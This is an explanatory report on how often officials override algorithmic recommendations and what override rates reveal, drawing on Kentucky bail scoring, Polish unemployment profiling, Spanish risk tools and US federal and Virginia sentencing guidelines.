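# How often people override algorithmic recommendations, and whether overriding helps: evidence from courts, child welfare, job centres, lending and medicine

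## What is an override, and what does an override rate measure?

In algorithmic decision support, a computer scores or sorts cases and a person makes the final decision. Courts use it to decide who waits for trial at home, lenders to decide who gets a loan, and employers to decide whom to interview. It predates the current wave of AI; Kentucky began using risk scores for arrested people in 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025).

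An override is a human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Institutions permit overrides in the hope that people will correct the algorithm's mistakes and consider facts it does not use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes both this hope and the worry that overrides will bring back the human bias and error that led institutions to adopt algorithms.

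Regulators want people to be able to override algorithmic recommendations, and increasingly want a count of how often they do. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text, July 2026), people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks for a log of overrides with the reasons for each in its *Human review* guidance.

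The count is hard to interpret, though. The EDPS checklist also treats a system that needs frequent human correction as badly designed and unfit for use, so a high rate may reflect a poor algorithm as easily as an alert reviewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about correction rates and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

### One case, from data to decision

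In the summer of 2011, Kentucky's formula for scoring defendants consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A hypothetical defendant with no verified local address (2 points), no verified means of support (1), another case pending (7), and past convictions for misdemeanors (2) and a felony (1) would score 13 out of a possible 24. The score is a rough prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or have a new arrest before trial.

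Kentucky then classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges saw only the risk level, so a 13 looked the same as a 6.

In June 2011 the state legislature added recommendations to the risk scores. It recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The invented defendant, who scored 13, therefore gets a recommendation of no money bail. If the same person were on probation for a felony, the extra point would make them high-risk, and there would be no recommendation.

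Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this step a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and notes that many different recommendations can fit the same predictions. The choice of cutoff depends on which mistakes one is willing to tolerate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain that a lower cutoff for "high risk" flags more people who would have caused no trouble, while a higher one misses more people who would have.

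The judge makes the final decision. Setting no money bail matches the recommendation and counts as adherence. Setting money bail is a harsh override because it is more severe for the defendant than the recommendation. If an algorithm recommends detention and the judge releases the person, the override is lenient. Kentucky's 2011 rule never recommended anything severe, so judges could not make lenient overrides.

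### Agreement that the algorithm caused

A decision counts as adherence if it matches the recommendation, whatever the reason for the match. Between March and June 2011, before the recommendation existed, Kentucky judges set no money bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. If the new law had changed no judge's mind, about a third of their decisions in those cases would still have counted as adherence.

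Deference is narrower than adherence. It covers only cases where a person followed the recommendation but would have decided differently without it. Measuring it requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Laboratory studies can find this out by asking for a judgment before and after showing the algorithm's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports two figures from a design of this kind. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's recommendation. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their decision to match the system's.

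The two can be far apart. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, disagrees with the algorithm at first in 200, and on seeing its advice gives way in 60 of those. The agreement fraction is 86%. The switch fraction is 30%, and only those 60 decisions are deference. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into their formal definition of reliance, which is the probability that the person goes with the AI given that the two recommendations differ:

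γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

Reliance has no meaning when the person and the algorithm agree from the start. A log of final decisions is not enough to calculate γ, because it doesn't include the person's own first answer. The EDPS checklist suggests a partial remedy, periodically testing operators without the system.

Adherence also does not show that anyone looked at the case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who concentrates on the candidates a tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A table of outcomes would record those rejections the same way as rejections made after a full reading.

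*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines two opposite tendencies described in laboratory work. Algorithm aversion is the habit of discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the available human. Automation bias is the habit of deferring to an algorithm so much that people miss errors they had the information to catch.

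It can be hard to tell whether people rely on advice too much or too little. Guo and colleagues point to experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of the loss in those experiments came from accepting bad advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this contradiction by measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they choose when to follow it.

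### A different cutoff or a different ranking

A similar separation applies to overrides in the field. Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 defendants, recommends release for the 900 with the lowest scores and detention for the other 100. A judge detains 90 of the 900 and releases 50 of the 100. That makes 140 overrides, an overall rate of 14%. But the judge departed from 10% of the release recommendations and from 50% of the detention recommendations, and 14% describes neither. It mostly reflects the mix of cases. With the same 10% and 50% and a split of 700 to 300, the overall rate would be 22%. (The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied showed the same lopsided pattern, at 12% and 54%, with 18% overall.)

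Moving the algorithm's cutoff changes which decisions count as overrides, even if the judge's decisions stay the same. If the designers become stricter, they might also recommend detention for the 100 next-highest scorers, of whom the judge had detained 40 and released 60. The 40 would stop being harsh overrides and the 60 would become lenient ones. If the designers instead become more generous, they might recommend release for the lower-scoring half of the original 100, of whom the judge had released 35 and detained 15. The 35 would then stop being lenient overrides and the 15 would become harsh ones.

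| Recommended for release / detention | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 | 105 of 950 (11%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 12% |
| 900 / 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 14% |
| 800 / 200 | 50 of 800 (6%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 16% |

The judge releases the same 860 people and detains the same 140 in every row, but the override rate goes from 12% to 16%.

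A judge may depart from a recommendation for either of two reasons. The first is that the judge wants a different cutoff. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk, but thinks only 860 of the 900 recommended for release should be released, would detain the 40 with the highest scores and override nothing else. The second is that the judge ranks defendants differently, believing one is riskier than another regardless of their scores.

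The judge in the example must be doing some re-ranking, because the overrides go in both directions. A judge who only changes the release threshold would be either always harsher or always more lenient than the algorithm. Releasing 860 people in the algorithm's order would have meant detaining the 140 highest scorers. The judge released at least 50 of those and detained at least 50 lower scorers in their place.

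Overrides test a judge's predictive skill only when they change the algorithm's ranking, so that the judge releases some people it rates as riskier than others who are detained. Angelova and colleagues explain why by holding the number of releases fixed. If a judge changes only the risk cutoff for release, the algorithm would release the same people at that rate, so missed court dates and rearrests would be the same. The judge could override hundreds of recommendations this way without revealing any skill at prediction or lack of it. A judge who re-ranks people will see less misconduct than the algorithm would at the same release rate if the changes were good, and more if they were bad. This comparison is hard to make because nobody observes what detained people would have done if released.

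People may re-rank cases for more than one reason. Angelova and colleagues reproduce a report that went to a judge in the large mid-Atlantic city they studied. The defendant scored 4 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person reporting. A pretrial officer urged a harsh override, citing a threat to a victim, a witness or the community; signs of mental illness; and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges. The threat and the illness are private information, meaning facts that the person can see but the algorithm does not use. The city's scoring system already uses pretrial release status, so the officer may have wanted to give it more weight.

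The distinction between cutoff and ranking is less clear when the decision-maker has other aims. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed pretrial officers across the United States. One would override a release recommendation for a homeless daily heroin user for fear that the person would die. Another would not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offenses because of how it would look. Both officers are formally re-ranking defendants, but neither is trying to predict a missed court date or a new arrest, so the outcomes of their overrides provide little evidence of how well they could predict either. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law in their city allows judges to consider only pretrial misconduct. At sentencing, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence too.

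### Why published rates are hard to compare

Studies define overrides differently. A judge might set bail at $500 after a lenient recommendation. In Albright's study of Kentucky, where that recommendation meant no money bail, the order is a harsh override whether or not the defendant pays. Angelova and colleagues, who studied a mid-Atlantic city, count defendants who pay as released and those who do not as detained. By their definition, the same order follows the recommendation if the defendant pays that day but is a harsh override if the defendant cannot pay, even though the judge has done nothing different.

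The way overrides are counted can change the rate substantially. In the mid-Atlantic data, which cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in the September 2023 working paper, 37% of released defendants had monetary conditions. Some of them had detention recommendations. Even if every released defendant with a detention recommendation had monetary conditions, Kentucky's definition would raise the harsh override rate from 12% of release recommendations to roughly 38%.

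It also matters whether the person saw a recommendation. McKay sets out Albright's four arrangements: no algorithm, a prediction only, a prediction with a recommendation, and a binding rule. Strictly speaking, a person can override a recommendation only in the third. In the spring of 2011, Kentucky judges chose something harsher than release without money bail in 68% of low- and moderate-risk cases, but none of those decisions was an override because the judges had not yet been given a recommendation. After June, the same order in the same kind of case counted as an override. If a system shows only scores, a researcher can still pick a cutoff and count departures from it, but the rate then depends on the cutoff chosen.

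Partial changes are also hard to classify, because many recommendations are amounts or plans that a reviewer can accept in part. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) describes operators who reviewed an algorithm's recommended money transfers. They could only accept a recommendation or replace it, so even a small revision counted as manual. The paper measures adoption as a share of the money moved, regardless of the number of recommendations. An operator who accepts nine transfers of $1,000 and replaces a tenth with a manual transfer of $9,000 has an adoption rate of 90% by count and 50% by value.

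An override rate also depends on whose departures are counted. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, with a supervisor's approval, before the judge had decided anything. Some departures are never recorded. Virginia's officers must justify a formal override in writing, and under state guidelines they should not override more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found officers who stayed within the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without registering an override. When a defendant was on the cusp between two recommendations, one officer would go back to the answers on employment and drug history and "play with it" to see whether the recommendation changed. If an officer keeps answers that change the recommendation and then follows the new one, the file shows adherence.

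## What does a very low override rate show?

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. The counsellors who ran it could change the result, and in the first six months they did so in 0.58% of cases. The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy, which had introduced the algorithm, took the low figure as a sign that the algorithm sorted people well, but the ministry's own documents contained reasons to doubt this.

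### Poland's three profiles

The law called the groups profiles of assistance. Profile I was for people with the best prospects, who mainly got help finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Profile III was for people with the worst prospects, who were ineligible for most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that the programmes meant for profile III existed only in some places and reached few people there. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 63–68% in profile II and 29–35% in profile III.

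The program chose a profile from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from the job centre's records. The counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists, which the ministry advised counsellors not to show the unemployed person. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The points went into two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to take a job. More points meant that a person was further from work or less ready for it. Fixed boundaries on the totals determined the profile.

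Most statistical profiling tools predict how likely someone is to stay unemployed, and analysts can check the prediction against what happens. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues explain that the Polish tool was instead meant to measure a hidden trait, "employment potential", but its designers never properly tested whether it did. They also adjusted the scoring to bring the share of people in each profile close to targets they had set in advance. This makes it hard to define an error, because a counsellor who thought a profile unsuitable had no agreed outcome to check it against.

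A counsellor had to type a justification into the system to change a profile. The unemployed person could ask for a new profiling but had no separate right of appeal, so the counsellor was the main safeguard against a bad profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) held in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018) that the constitution did not require a separate right of appeal. But it struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, and the government abolished profiling the next year.

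### Where the 0.6% comes from

Delobelle, Scott and colleagues write in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. They give no period and cite a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that staff changed the profile in 0.58% of all profiling cases, citing a 2015 letter from the ministry to job centre directors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues trace the figure to a 2014 ministry report on the reasons for changing profiles and say it covers the first six months.

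So the figure describes the launch of the system, when job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later. Corrections still stayed below 4% of profiles. There is no newer rate because profiling ended in 2019.

Counsellors also differed a good deal. In those first months, 51.7% of them changed no profiles, and in 32% of job centres nobody changed any. (The 2015 letter gives the share who changed at least one as 49.3%, so the two shares add up to 101% rather than 100%.) At a rate of 0.58%, a counsellor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have changed one or two profiles.

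The ministry's analysts proposed to rely on counsellors' intuition and treat each correction as a sign that the tool had assessed someone wrongly. Since corrections were rare and staff had not objected in large numbers, the analysts concluded that the tool worked. But the 2014 report that gives the 0.58% figure also noted that counsellors avoided making corrections. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of ready-made reasons for a change.

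### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same algorithm, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as the four types of factors that shape this kind of oversight.

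Job centres earned bonuses for getting people into work, which encouraged them to concentrate on those who were easy to place. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that profile III was "a big plus" because "I don't have to take care of them". A counsellor with that view had little reason to move someone up to profile II. Under the ministry's handbook, counsellors could change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers. This helps catch people who game the questionnaire but does little for those the scoring has misjudged.

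The main organisational problem was lack of time. In one short-staffed job centre, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. Across the country, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry data, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Writing a justification for an override would have taken up a noticeable part of the interview.

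The software also put some pressure on counsellors to keep the computed profile. It recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. It also displayed a warning that counsellors "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Counsellors could accept the computed profile without explanation.

According to GISWatch, many counsellors treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly, because they chose most of the answers. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for homeless clients one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene.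 Each choice could lead to a different score, so a counsellor could shape the recommendation and then follow it, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did.

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 job centres and asked how often they corrected a profile that seemed wrong.

| When the profile seemed wrong, the counsellor corrected it | Share of counsellors |
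|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| In half of cases | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of counsellors usually or always left in place a profile they thought was wrong, so some disagreement was recorded as agreement. But this probably does not explain most of the low override rate. If "mostly" means three-quarters of the time and "mostly not" means a quarter, the average counsellor corrected about 58% of the profiles that seemed wrong. An override rate below 4% would then mean that profiles seemed wrong in fewer than 7% of cases. This is a rough estimate, and counsellors may have overstated how often they acted, but it suggests that in most cases they either found the profile acceptable or never formed a view of their own.

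### Two low rates from Spain

Two Spanish systems have low reported override rates. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its rating in about 3% of assessments. Spanish police use VioGén to grade the risk of further violence against women who have reported a violent partner or former partner. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the computed risk level in 95% of cases.

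VioGén's rules, unlike Poland's, held down the override rate because officers could raise the computed level but not lower it. An officer who thought the level was too high had to accept it. Both Spanish figures predate 2025, and the 95% does not apply to VioGén 2, the version Spain has since introduced.

### Four explanations of a low rate

Institutions tend to prefer the explanation that the algorithm is usually right and leaves little to correct. The Polish evidence for this is weak. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) describes a state audit office inspection which found that unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the profiling questions in most of the job centres visited. The auditors warned that this could produce unsuitable profiles. In a ministry survey of 327 job centres in spring 2016, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support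 better. Some of that discontent was about the rules attached to each profile, which 54.1% found too inflexible, so the survey does not show that the sorting itself was wrong.

The override rate can also be low because the person would have made the same decisions alone. This agreement doesn't prove the decisions are accurate, since a person and an algorithm can make the same mistake. If both treat a long spell without work as a sign of low motivation, they will agree about many people and be wrong about some of them. In Poland, the counsellor supplied 16 of the 24 answers used to compute the profile, so the profile partly reflected the counsellor's own impression and the two were likely to agree.

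A very low override rate may also mean that the person trusts the algorithm and gives up a different view, or never forms one. Letting the computer decide is easy when an interview lasts only five minutes.

Finally, the person may disagree with the recommendation but follow it because overriding takes effort or attracts attention. This is also deference, but it needs a different remedy, because better training in spotting errors will do little for a counsellor who has already spotted one and does not want to write the justification.

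### What the rate implies about missed errors

Some arithmetic shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases. People catch a share *d* of its errors, and they wrongly change a share *f* of its correct outputs. Then:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases (*e*), and people catch 50% of its errors (*d*) but also change 5% of its correct outputs (*f*). They override 100 of its 200 errors and 40 of its 800 correct outputs, so the override rate is 14%. If every caught error leads to the right decision, 100 of the 140 overrides (71%) are right, and the number of wrong decisions falls from 200 to 140, made up of 100 missed errors and 40 new ones. When there are two possible decisions and all mistakes count equally, overrides improve accuracy whenever more than half of them are right.

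The formula also gives an upper limit on how many errors people can be catching. Even if every override is right (*f* = 0), *d* cannot exceed the override rate divided by *e*. The table shows this limit for override rates close to those reported for Poland in the first six months, for RisCanvi and for VioGén.

| Algorithm wrong in | Most errors caught at a 0.6% override rate | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
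| 1% of cases | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% of cases | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% of cases | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% of cases | 3% | 15% | 25% |

If the Polish algorithm was wrong about one person in five, counsellors caught at most 3% of its errors by overriding it. They could have caught half its errors only if it was wrong in about 1.2% of cases or fewer. That would be remarkable accuracy for a tool that nobody had properly validated and that relied on answers collected in 20 seconds each. Counsellors may have prevented other errors by choosing the answers carefully, but the override rate doesn't count those.

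The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of *e*, which cannot come from the override rate alone. The ministry's reasoning was therefore circular. It inferred from the low override rate that *e* was small, which follows only if *d* is known to be high, but the ministry noted in its own report that counsellors avoided corrections.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Decisions made without the algorithm's recommendations show what people would have done alone. Suppose counsellors override 6 of 1,000 recommendations when they can see them. A second group handles similar cases with the recommendations hidden, and a researcher later compares their decisions with the algorithm's. If they differ in about 6 cases per 1,000, counsellors tend to agree with the algorithm even without seeing its recommendations. If they differ in 150, seeing the recommendations changed roughly 144 decisions.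 Dane County in Wisconsin has made a comparison of this kind with judges. Such a comparison cannot show whether the changes improved decisions, because the people deciding alone may have been wrong.

A very low override rate also doesn't show whether people trust the recommendations or find overriding them too difficult. To find out, an institution can ask people privately what they think, as the 2019 survey did in general terms, or make overriding easier and see whether the rate rises. Poland came close to doing the second when the ministry added its list of ready-made reasons. But the rush to profile everyone already registered was also ending, so either change could have caused a later rise.

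Another approach is to look at scores known to be wrong. An institution can plant a few in a test, or study a technical fault like the one that gave child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, incorrect scores. The share of these wrong scores that people override is a direct estimate of *d*, but only for errors of that kind, because a wildly implausible score is easier to catch than a slightly mistaken one.

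The remaining test is whether people are more likely to override the algorithm when it is wrong. If the algorithm is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and people override 6 at random, they will catch about one error. If 5 of the 6 overridden cases are errors, they are choosing well, but they still miss 195 errors. A reviewer can therefore have good judgement about when to step in and still be a weak safeguard. This test requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the Polish profiling system had no agreed standard for that.

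### A high rate proves no more

Suppose two reviewers each override half of 1,000 recommendations. The first reviewer's algorithm is wrong in 200 cases, and the reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to override each recommendation. On average, this reverses 100 errors and 400 correct recommendations, so only 20% of the overrides are right and wrong decisions rise from 200 to 500. The second reviewer's algorithm is wrong in 600 cases, but the reviewer corrects 480 of those errors and changes only 20 correct recommendations. As a result, 96% of the overrides are right and wrong decisions fall from 600 to 140.

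The same override rate, such as 50%, can have different causes. Clinicians dismiss most drug-safety alerts, for instance, but that rate alone cannot show whether the alerts are mostly useless or the clinicians are careless.

Knowing the algorithm's error rate would also help in interpreting the override rate. If an algorithm is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, at most 200 overrides can be right, so someone who overrides it 500 times must be wrong at least 300 times.

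## How have judges treated sentencing guidelines since 1987?

Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines for federal sentences, and the first Guidelines Manual appeared in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). Federal judges have been accepting or rejecting scored recommendations since then, and the government publishes how often they do each.

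### From an offence to a range

The manual's sentencing table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. Each cell contains a range in months.

A hypothetical defendant hands a bank teller a note demanding cash, leaves with $5,000 and later pleads guilty. Robbery starts at offense level 20. Taking a bank's money adds 2 levels, and an early guilty plea usually removes 3, which leaves 19. The defendant has served two earlier sentences, one of two years (3 points) and one of 90 days (2 points). Those 5 points mean criminal history category III. For level 19 and category III, the sentencing table gives a range of 37 to 46 months. With a clean record, the range would be 30 to 37 months.

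This works much like Kentucky's bail formula, except that the range is based on how severely Congress and the Commission want to punish a given crime, not on a forecast of what the offender will do. A judge who gives a robber 24 months instead of 37 to 46 may have a different view of what robbery deserves, and nothing the robber does later could show who was right. Federal sentencing therefore provides good evidence on how often officials follow a recommendation, and on how the law affects this, but very little on whether their overrides are accurate.

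The guidelines also recommend a range instead of a single sentence. If the range is 37 to 46 months, a judge who chooses 37 months and one who chooses 46 both follow it. Wider ranges would raise the adherence rate even if judges imposed the same sentences.

### Four changes in the law

The guidelines originally bound judges, who could depart from the range only for circumstances that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges on departures. The share of sentences within the range fell from roughly 70% in the mid-1990s to about 64% in fiscal year 2001, although reductions that prosecutors sought caused part of the fall. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which made appeal courts examine departures afresh and tightened reporting on judges. By early 2004 the share had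 risen to about 72%.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the maximum sentence. It therefore made the guidelines advisory. In the year after the decision, about 62% of sentences fell within the guideline range.

Since *Booker*, judges have been able to leave the range through a departure, which relies on a reason listed in the manual, or a variance, which relies on the broader factors in the sentencing statute. In *Gall* (2007) the Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges on sentences outside the range as well as inside it, and in *Kimbrough* (2007) it let judges reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy. By 2016 the share of sentences within the range had fallen to 48.6%.

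The table changed much less than its legal force during these years, so the swings suggest that many judges had been following it because they had to. The swings don't measure deference exactly, since prosecutors also changed what they charged and what discounts they offered. The range still pulled sentences towards it after it became advisory, which is partly why the Court in *Peugh* (2013) barred judges from using a harsher range adopted after the crime.

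### Whose overrides are they?

Prosecutors request many of the sentences that fall below the guideline range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* separates these from the rest, and its categories for fiscal year 2025 add up as follows.

| Sentence | Cases | Share of 66,036 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below it, where prosecutors proposed or agreed to this | 16,636 | 25.2% |
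| Below it, where they did not | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above it | 3,139 | 4.8% |

If every sentence outside the guideline range counts as an override, the override rate is 48.5%. Excluding the lenient sentences that prosecutors supported, it is about 23%, which still includes some harsh sentences that prosecutors requested. The most common named reasons for prosecutors to support a lower sentence are "substantial assistance", meaning help in investigating other people (8.2% of all cases), and quick guilty pleas under early disposition programmes (6.1%).

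District figures can mislead for the same reason. In 2025, only 27.4% of sentences in the Southern District of California, which includes San Diego, fell within the guideline range. But 48.1% were early disposition departures, which prosecutors sponsor, and 10.3% were variances. In the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, 11.8% fell within the range and 71.7% were variances. In the Western District of Texas, 76.4% fell within the range.

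The national share of sentences within the guideline range also depends on the kinds of cases that reach court. It dropped from 50.4% in 2020 to 42.8% in 2021, then rose from 42.4% in 2023 to 51.5% in 2025, its highest level in ten years. In 2025, 69.8% of immigration sentences fell within the range, compared with 40.3% of all others, and immigration made up 38% of cases. Had it made up 30%, the national share would have been about 49% with no change in how judges treated either group, so the recent rise does not by itself show that judges are returning to the guidelines.

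### What the 2025 amendment removed

Until November 2025, a federal judge calculated the guideline range, considered the departures in the manual, and then considered the statutory factors. The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed the second step on 1 November because courts had come to rely on the statutory factors instead, according to its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). The amendment deleted most departures from the manual, though the sentence reduction for substantial assistance remains in another form.

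Judges shifted towards variances partly for procedural reasons. In *Irizarry* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges could impose a variance without the advance notice they had to give for a departure, which the National Law Review describes as another reason to prefer variances. In fiscal year 2025, judges acting without prosecutors' support went below the range through 11,349 variances and only 933 departures.

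A judge can still give the same sentence for the same reason, but must now record it as a variance. This matters for the statistics because the Commission's headline figures count departures and within-range sentences together as "Sentences Under the Guidelines Manual". In 2025, that category made up 68.8% of cases and variances the other 31.2%.

That year, 2,045 sentences were departures for reasons other than substantial assistance or early disposition. If judges had recorded all of them as variances, the variance share would have been 34.3%, and judges would have appeared to ignore the manual more often even though no sentence had changed. The within-range share would still have been 51.5%, so it is the safer figure for comparing years before and after the amendment. Fiscal year 2025 ended a month before the change, so it is the last full year of figures under the old rules.

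### Differences between judges, and between races

One purpose of the guidelines was to stop sentences from depending on which judge a defendant got. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. Courthouses generally assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should see similar defendants, and lasting differences in their sentences reflect the judges. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added about three months to a sentence before *Booker* and about six months after the 2007 decisions.

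Racial gaps widened as well, at least on the Commission's measure. Its 2012 report on *Booker* compared Black and white men's sentences after adjusting for the offence, the recommended sentence and other recorded facts. Black men's were 5.5% longer in the PROTECT Act period and 19.5% longer between December 2007 and September 2011. The Commission's 2023 report put the gap at 13.4% for fiscal years 2017 to 2021.

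Researchers disagree about how much judges contributed to the wider racial gap in sentences after *Booker*. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew by almost two months, or 4% of the average sentence, and that the gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, also found that disparities grew, but they attributed this mainly to mandatory minimum sentences. In their analysis, loosening the guidelines otherwise left racial gaps unchanged or reduced them.

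Their explanation works even if judges treat everyone alike. Suppose two groups of defendants face a range starting at 70 months, and a judge would now like to give everyone 50. If a statute sets a 60-month minimum for one group, its members get 60 months while the others get 50. If that group is disproportionately Black, the 10-month difference will appear in the statistics as a racial gap. Yang found that prosecutors charged Black defendants with longer mandatory minimums after *Booker*, so the two accounts partly agree, but they differ over how much judges added to the gap.

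### Virginia's risk score

Judges override Virginia's voluntary guidelines less often than the advisory federal ones. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) found that 81.4% of 17,866 felony sentences in fiscal year 2025 agreed with the guidelines, while 9.6% fell below them and 9.0% above. One likely reason is that Virginia based its recommendations for nonviolent offenders without a violent record on the time such people used to serve, so they partly describe what courts were already doing. For people with current or past violent convictions, the state set longer recommendations, up to six times the historical time served. Agreement is lower in those cases, at 77% against 83% elsewhere, and about 69% of the overrides in them are below the guidelines.

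Virginia also gives judges a prediction. When the state abolished parole in the 1990s, it needed prison space for violent offenders, and the legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders out of prison. Virginia began using the resulting risk score statewide in July 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the guidelines recommended jail or prison and the defendant had no violent conviction. The score predicted whether a person would have a new felony conviction within three years. If it was below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which usually meant probation, or a short jail term instead of prison.

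Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in a working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, that judges diverted 44% of the people with a tick recommending diversion and 16% of those without one. Judges could ignore the recommendation without writing a justification, because a sentence in the ordinary range still complied with the guidelines. Judges also did not always choose the sentence themselves, since most cases ended in guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the lawyers had already negotiated. About 30% of apparently eligible defendants had no recorded score.

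*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found a similar rate in 2016, when 42% of low-risk defendants received an alternative sentence. The rate varied widely between judges. Many of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and alternative sentences were more common where treatment was available. Others disliked the idea of the score, including one who paid it little attention and compared it to consulting a psychic.

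#### How much the recommendation changed

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation changed judges' decisions or just matched what they would have done anyway. They compared defendants just below the cutoff for diversion with those just above it, two groups that were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but many of the people they diverted would probably have avoided incarceration without it.

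Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in incarceration or sentence length among eligible defendants when they compared them with ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, although the policy did not call for this. If so, the 6-point gap at the cutoff reflects both extra leniency toward defendants with a tick and extra severity toward those without one.

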